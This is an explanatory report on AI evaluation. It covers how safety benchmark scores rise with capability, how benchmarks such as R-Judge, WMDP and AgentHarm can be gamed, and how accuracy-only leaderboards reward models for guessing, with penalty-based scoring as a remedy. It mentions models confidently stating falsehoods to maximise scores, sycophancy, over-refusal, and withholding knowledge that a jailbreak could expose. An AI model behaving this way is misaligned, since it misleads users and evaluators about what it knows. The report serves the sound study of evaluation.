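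In other cases a safety score rises almost entirely because the model has become more competent. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models on planning physical actions, such as a robot's. Among 18 open models, larger ones produced a higher share of safe plans, but mainly because more of their plans were workable. A separate measure of safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57% regardless of size. If half of every model's workable plans are safe, a small model with 40% workable plans has a safety rate of 20%, while a large model with 80% reaches 40% only because more of its plans are workable.

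Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much work it takes to make a larger model equally safe. If the effort for a given risk grows as Nᵅ, where N is the model's size, scaling helps when α is below 1, because the effort grows more slowly than the model. Experiments on Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gave these estimates:

| Problem to correct | Estimated α | Extra effort for a model ten times larger |
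|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | None (about 0.9 times as much) |
| Risky stated preferences | 0.48 | About 3 times as much |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | About 8 times as much |

The order matches the correlations in *Safetywashing*, where truthfulness rose with capability and resistance to sycophancy fell. But the order comes from a small preprint by a single author, who considers its sycophancy result undetermined. The growth rates also rose towards 1 among the larger models.

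### How much depends on the models

A set of models ranging from tiny to very large will produce high correlations more easily than a set of close rivals, because capability varies more. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* also included eight related Qwen models, so they carry less information than 26 independent models would. Even if all 26 were independent, the correlation of 0.33 for Discrim-Eval would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the 0.40 cutoff can't reliably separate low correlations from moderate ones.

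Ren and colleagues write that their results generally don't change markedly when they use base models instead of chat models. That holds for TruthfulQA (0.70 and 0.81), but some of the figures for bias and ethics change sign. The correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions is 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models, and for CrowS-Pairs it is −0.32 and 0.29. Results may also depend on when a study was done, since Canale lists an earlier one in which the largest pretrained models were the least truthful, the opposite of what *Safetywashing* reports.

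Wang and colleagues found a correlation between two safety benchmarks that disappeared when they tested more models. Among their first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 gave a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5.

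The sign of the correlation can also change between model generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, with higher scores for more flattery. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Google may have changed its training in between, which would mean that developers can break a link between capability and bad behaviour.

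The largest recent test supports the general pattern better than it supports any single figure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated about as strongly with capability tests as with tests of other safety concepts, with an average difference of only 0.04 in favour of capability. They repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, and the ninth pointed the same way in both but was no longer statistically certain.

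Their clearer finding is that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Capability tests ranked the models in similar orders, but the correlations between two refusal tests or two bias tests were often near or below zero. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did. Format may therefore explain part of what Ren and colleagues found, since several of the safety tests whose scores rose with capability were question-and-answer tests, like the capability tests. Format can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench uses a language model as judge and its scores still rose with capability.

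### Gaming a benchmark that ignores capability

Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. R-Judge shows how bad such a measure can be. About 52.7% of its 571 records are unsafe, and its headline number is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

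F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also scored the same answers in two other ways. The table shows how each of the three measures relates to MMLU scores and what score a program could get without reading the records.

| Measure on R-Judge | Correlation with MMLU | Best score for always giving the same answer |
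|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Share of safe records judged safe | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Average success on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The second measure is the best of the three by the test in *Safetywashing*, because it is almost unrelated to capability. It is also the easiest to game, since a model that labels everything safe gets a perfect score. The third is harder to game this way but rises with capability, probably because telling dangerous actions from harmless ones takes understanding. Safety researchers who avoid every benchmark that rises with capability would therefore also avoid some that measure real skill at recognising danger.

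Refusal can be gamed in the same way. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between scores on tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of not refusing harmless ones, so models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second. On WMDP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A low WMDP score can therefore mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge but won't share it, in which case a jailbreak could expose it.

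A model can also appear safe because it is less capable. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared directly, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score.

### What companies publish and what the field rewards

Desai and colleagues listed which of their 56 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of 11 commercial models from April 2025 to March 2026. Eight announcements included MMLU or MMLU-Pro, but only four included any of the safety benchmarks. The announcements of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 included accuracy on BBQ. It was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Opus 4.6. xAI reported sycophancy and WMDP for Grok 4.1.

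BBQ accuracy is a poor choice for measuring bias. Desai and colleagues found that its correlation with reasoning tests is 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning will raise its score even if it is no less prejudiced. Ren and colleagues had given a similar warning two years earlier.

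The list includes only benchmarks the researchers chose, so it omits the companies' own safety tests, and it ends in March 2026. It can show that BBQ, a poor measure of bias, remained in use, but not that companies chose it because its scores rise with capability. A simpler explanation is that BBQ was already well known.

Other recent work suggests that newer models don't improve on every safety measure. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on what the benchmark calls Capability, but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. This Capability score may not match general capability as Ren and colleagues measured it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more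 than greater capability would predict. A company that wants to show progress on safety can therefore choose among measures that give different results.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways the field rewards the wrong benchmarks. Work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher counts as safety research by default. Companies publish safety scores that rise with capability to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. Researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. All three are plausible, but the paper supports them with only a few examples. They could be tested directly by sampling grant applications, conference submissions or prize entries and checking whether those that relied on capability-linked benchmarks succeeded more often. Neither Desai and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues, who returned to the benchmarks in 2026, examined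 this.

One small piece of evidence points the other way. In 2024, reviewers for the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a paper in which Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to prefer measures that don't rise with scale.

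## Leaderboard scoring and hallucination

A model can raise some safety scores by declining to answer, but declining lowers its score on most leaderboards for general ability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this penalty is a large part of why language models still make things up. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. For example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

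Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining. Students have the same incentive to guess on multiple-choice exams that don't deduct marks for errors, and most leave nothing blank.

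### How few benchmarks credit "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring rules on four influential leaderboards: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten benchmarks on these leaderboards give no credit for abstaining.

The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly invented answer.

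Ten popular benchmarks are not a random sample, and the criticism fits some of them better than others. "I don't know" is seldom a sensible reply to the instructions in IFEval, and HELM's wider collection includes BBQ, a bias test on which "not enough information" is often the right answer. But the basic finding is hard to dispute, because anyone can read the scoring rules. Hugging Face's correction for random guessing didn't remove the incentive to guess, because a blank answer would still have lowered a model's total.

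### Making wrong answers cost something

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets a quarter of the 40 right and scores 70, with 30 false answers. The leaderboard ranks the second model higher, although a user who can't check the answers would probably prefer the first.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. The average gain from answering is then

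p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its confidence is greater than t and abstain otherwise. The table applies the rule to the two models.

| Threshold t | Deduction per error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 60 | **70** |
| 0.5 | 1 | **60** | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | **60** | −20 |
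| 0.9 | 9 | **60** | −200 |

The second model's guesses are right 25% of the time, so they raise its score only if t is below 0.25. (The 2025 paper misprints the deduction at 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.) Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. With a credit of 0.75 for each "I don't know", the first model would score 90 and the second 70.

Exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Examples include India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two additions, the first of which is to state the confidence threshold in the question itself. If a test deducts points without saying so, developers have to guess the size of the penalty, which determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. If the question states the rule, one model can do well under different rules by guessing when errors carry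 no penalty and holding back when the penalty is high.

The other is to apply the rule to the tests that already dominate the rankings, such as SWE-bench. Hallucination tests exist, but a developer who improves on one by teaching a model to abstain loses points on nearly all other tests. The paper contrasts this with a model that starts too many replies with "Certainly", which one small test could fix because dropping the word hardly affects any other score.

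### What the stated rule did in an experiment

A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in Nature in April 2026. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
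| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. Deducting 0.09 points per error would reverse their order. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%. It had scored lower earlier because it abstained, not because it knew less.

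SimpleQA also shows why a separate test may not be enough. It grades wrong answers separately from missing ones, but companies often quote only the accuracy figure, though its creators did not intend this.

The researchers then asked whether a developer would have reason to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. A model answers each question twice, then checks in a separate prompt whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it says "I don't know". The table gives points per 100 questions, first under ordinary accuracy and then with a stated deduction of one point per error.

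| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with safeguard | Stated deduction, alone | Stated deduction, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | **71** | 61 | 46 | **55** |
| GPT-5 | **49** | 42 | 18 | **30** |
| Grok 4 | **49** | 36 | 22 | **26** |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | **37** | 34 | 14 | **17** |

The safeguard reduced false answers in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a company that chooses by accuracy would reject it. When the scoring included the deduction, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

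The deduction accounted for most of this effect. The safeguard also raised all four scores when the researchers deducted points without telling the models. Telling the models the rule helped separately, because they then held back more on their own. Without the safeguard, Grok 4 scored 2 under the hidden deduction and 22 under the stated one.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped when the question stated that errors carried no penalty. But in that case they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. That result shows that a second attempt helps a little, but not that a model can abstain without lowering its ordinary accuracy score.

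### Whether scoring is a main cause

In Kalai and colleagues' theory, hallucination begins during pretraining, before leaderboards play any role. A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but no pattern connects a stranger's name with a birthday. If the date appears once in the training data, or never, the model has little basis for preferring it to the other 364 dates. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Other causes they list include errors in the training text and models poorly suited to a task, such as counting letters.

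Leaderboards enter the argument only at the next stage, to explain why later training doesn't remove hallucination. The evidence for this stage is weaker. The researchers prove that guessing maximises the score and observe that developers use scores to choose data and designs, but they did not compare developers who rely heavily on accuracy with those who don't.

Papers offer different explanations for the same stage. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the guessing incentive but adds that raters during training often prefer confident, fluent answers, which resembles the problem of tuning models to Chatbot Arena voters' tastes. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for a cause inside the network. These explanations are compatible, since scores and raters could both shape what happens inside a model.

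GPT-5-mini is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. OpenAI released the model even though it left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered and the main leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining, so developers can resist the incentive to guess. The choice lowered accuracy on that test by 4.6 points. This suggests that scoring discourages developers from reducing hallucination more than it causes hallucination. Three of the four researchers were or had been OpenAI employees, and the proposed rule would favour the company's newer model over its older one, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

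### Whether models know when they are unsure

The threshold rule works only if a model can distinguish a 60% chance of being right from a 90% chance. In the Nature experiment, models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025, so their stated confidence was far from their success rate.

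Other, more encouraging evidence suggests that models contain more information about their own reliability than they use. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of uncertainty in models' internal activity, and the safeguard worked because two answers to the same question tend to disagree when a model is guessing. Deducting points for wrong answers doesn't require models to be good at judging their reliability already, and it gives developers a reason to improve that ability.

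Calibration, which some researchers treat as a safety measure, is not a substitute for deducting points for wrong answers. A model would be perfectly calibrated if it answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time.

### Whether penalties make models too cautious

A ranking by hallucination rate alone would put a model that refuses everything first. The threshold rule is better designed because it also penalizes leaving questions blank unnecessarily. Suppose a model leaves 20 questions blank although it would have got 80% of them right. If each wrong answer loses one point, the model gives up 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12 points. If each wrong answer loses nine points, answering would have lost it 20 points, so it was right to leave them blank.

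Models can still abstain too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that, in a 50-question test, instructions to abstain when evidence was missing led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to withhold 10% of the answers they could have given, which is at most five questions.

Choosing the threshold is harder. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating a lift's weight limit does more harm than making up an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student study. No single deduction for wrong answers fits all these cases. Stating a threshold in the test makes the scoring fair but the test less realistic, because users rarely state one. The rule also allows only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it has no category for a partly informative answer, such as "sometime in autumn" when the question asks for a date.

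### Rankings that now deduct for errors

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in more than 40 topics. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), cites Kalai and colleagues for the point that many evaluations reward guessing. The test's main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. Under this scoring, a model should expect to gain from answering only when its chance of being right is above 0.5. The paper reported that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

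The test also counts towards the company's general ranking, the Intelligence Index. In version 5, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations 5%, according to a breakdown by the machine learning writer Raschka. Although accuracy counts twice as much, these weights would reverse the order of the two models in the worked example. The one that abstains would earn 11 points, with 6 for accuracy and all 5 for avoiding hallucinations. The guesser would earn at most 10.5, with 7 for accuracy and no more than 3.5 for avoiding hallucinations. The test also makes up 25% of a separate index for finance and accounting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

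This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for. A hallucination test now affects a main ranking, but it is a new test with its own scoring rule, and the older benchmarks are scored as before.

A similar example in medicine is RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. Models rate their confidence in each diagnosis. A confident error loses as many points as a confident right answer earns, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on its 200 cases. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 16 models, with 758, although Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Several models would have scored much better by answering "I don't know" more often.

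Developers have also changed what they report. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and its *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models but still does so. A low hallucination score may now help sell a model, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) suggests. Its headline presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate because it led AA-Omniscience with a score of 54. But Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a lower hallucination rate for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon (4%, compared with Carbon's 11%).

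There is little evidence that the new scoring has changed the models themselves. The best AA-Omniscience score is far above what most models scored when the test launched, but Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, and newer models also know more. Readers also need the hallucination rate, because a score of 54 on 100 questions could mean 77 right answers and 23 wrong ones, or 60 right, 6 wrong and 34 refusals. In April 2026 different models still led on accuracy and hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

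Hallucination rates also moved in opposite directions in recent releases from Meta and xAI, which were competing on the same leaderboards. Meta cut the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1 by nearly half, because the model refuses more often when it would otherwise be wrong. xAI's Grok 4.5 hallucinates significantly more than its predecessor. The Decoder reports that it has more knowledge but also gives wrong answers with more confidence.
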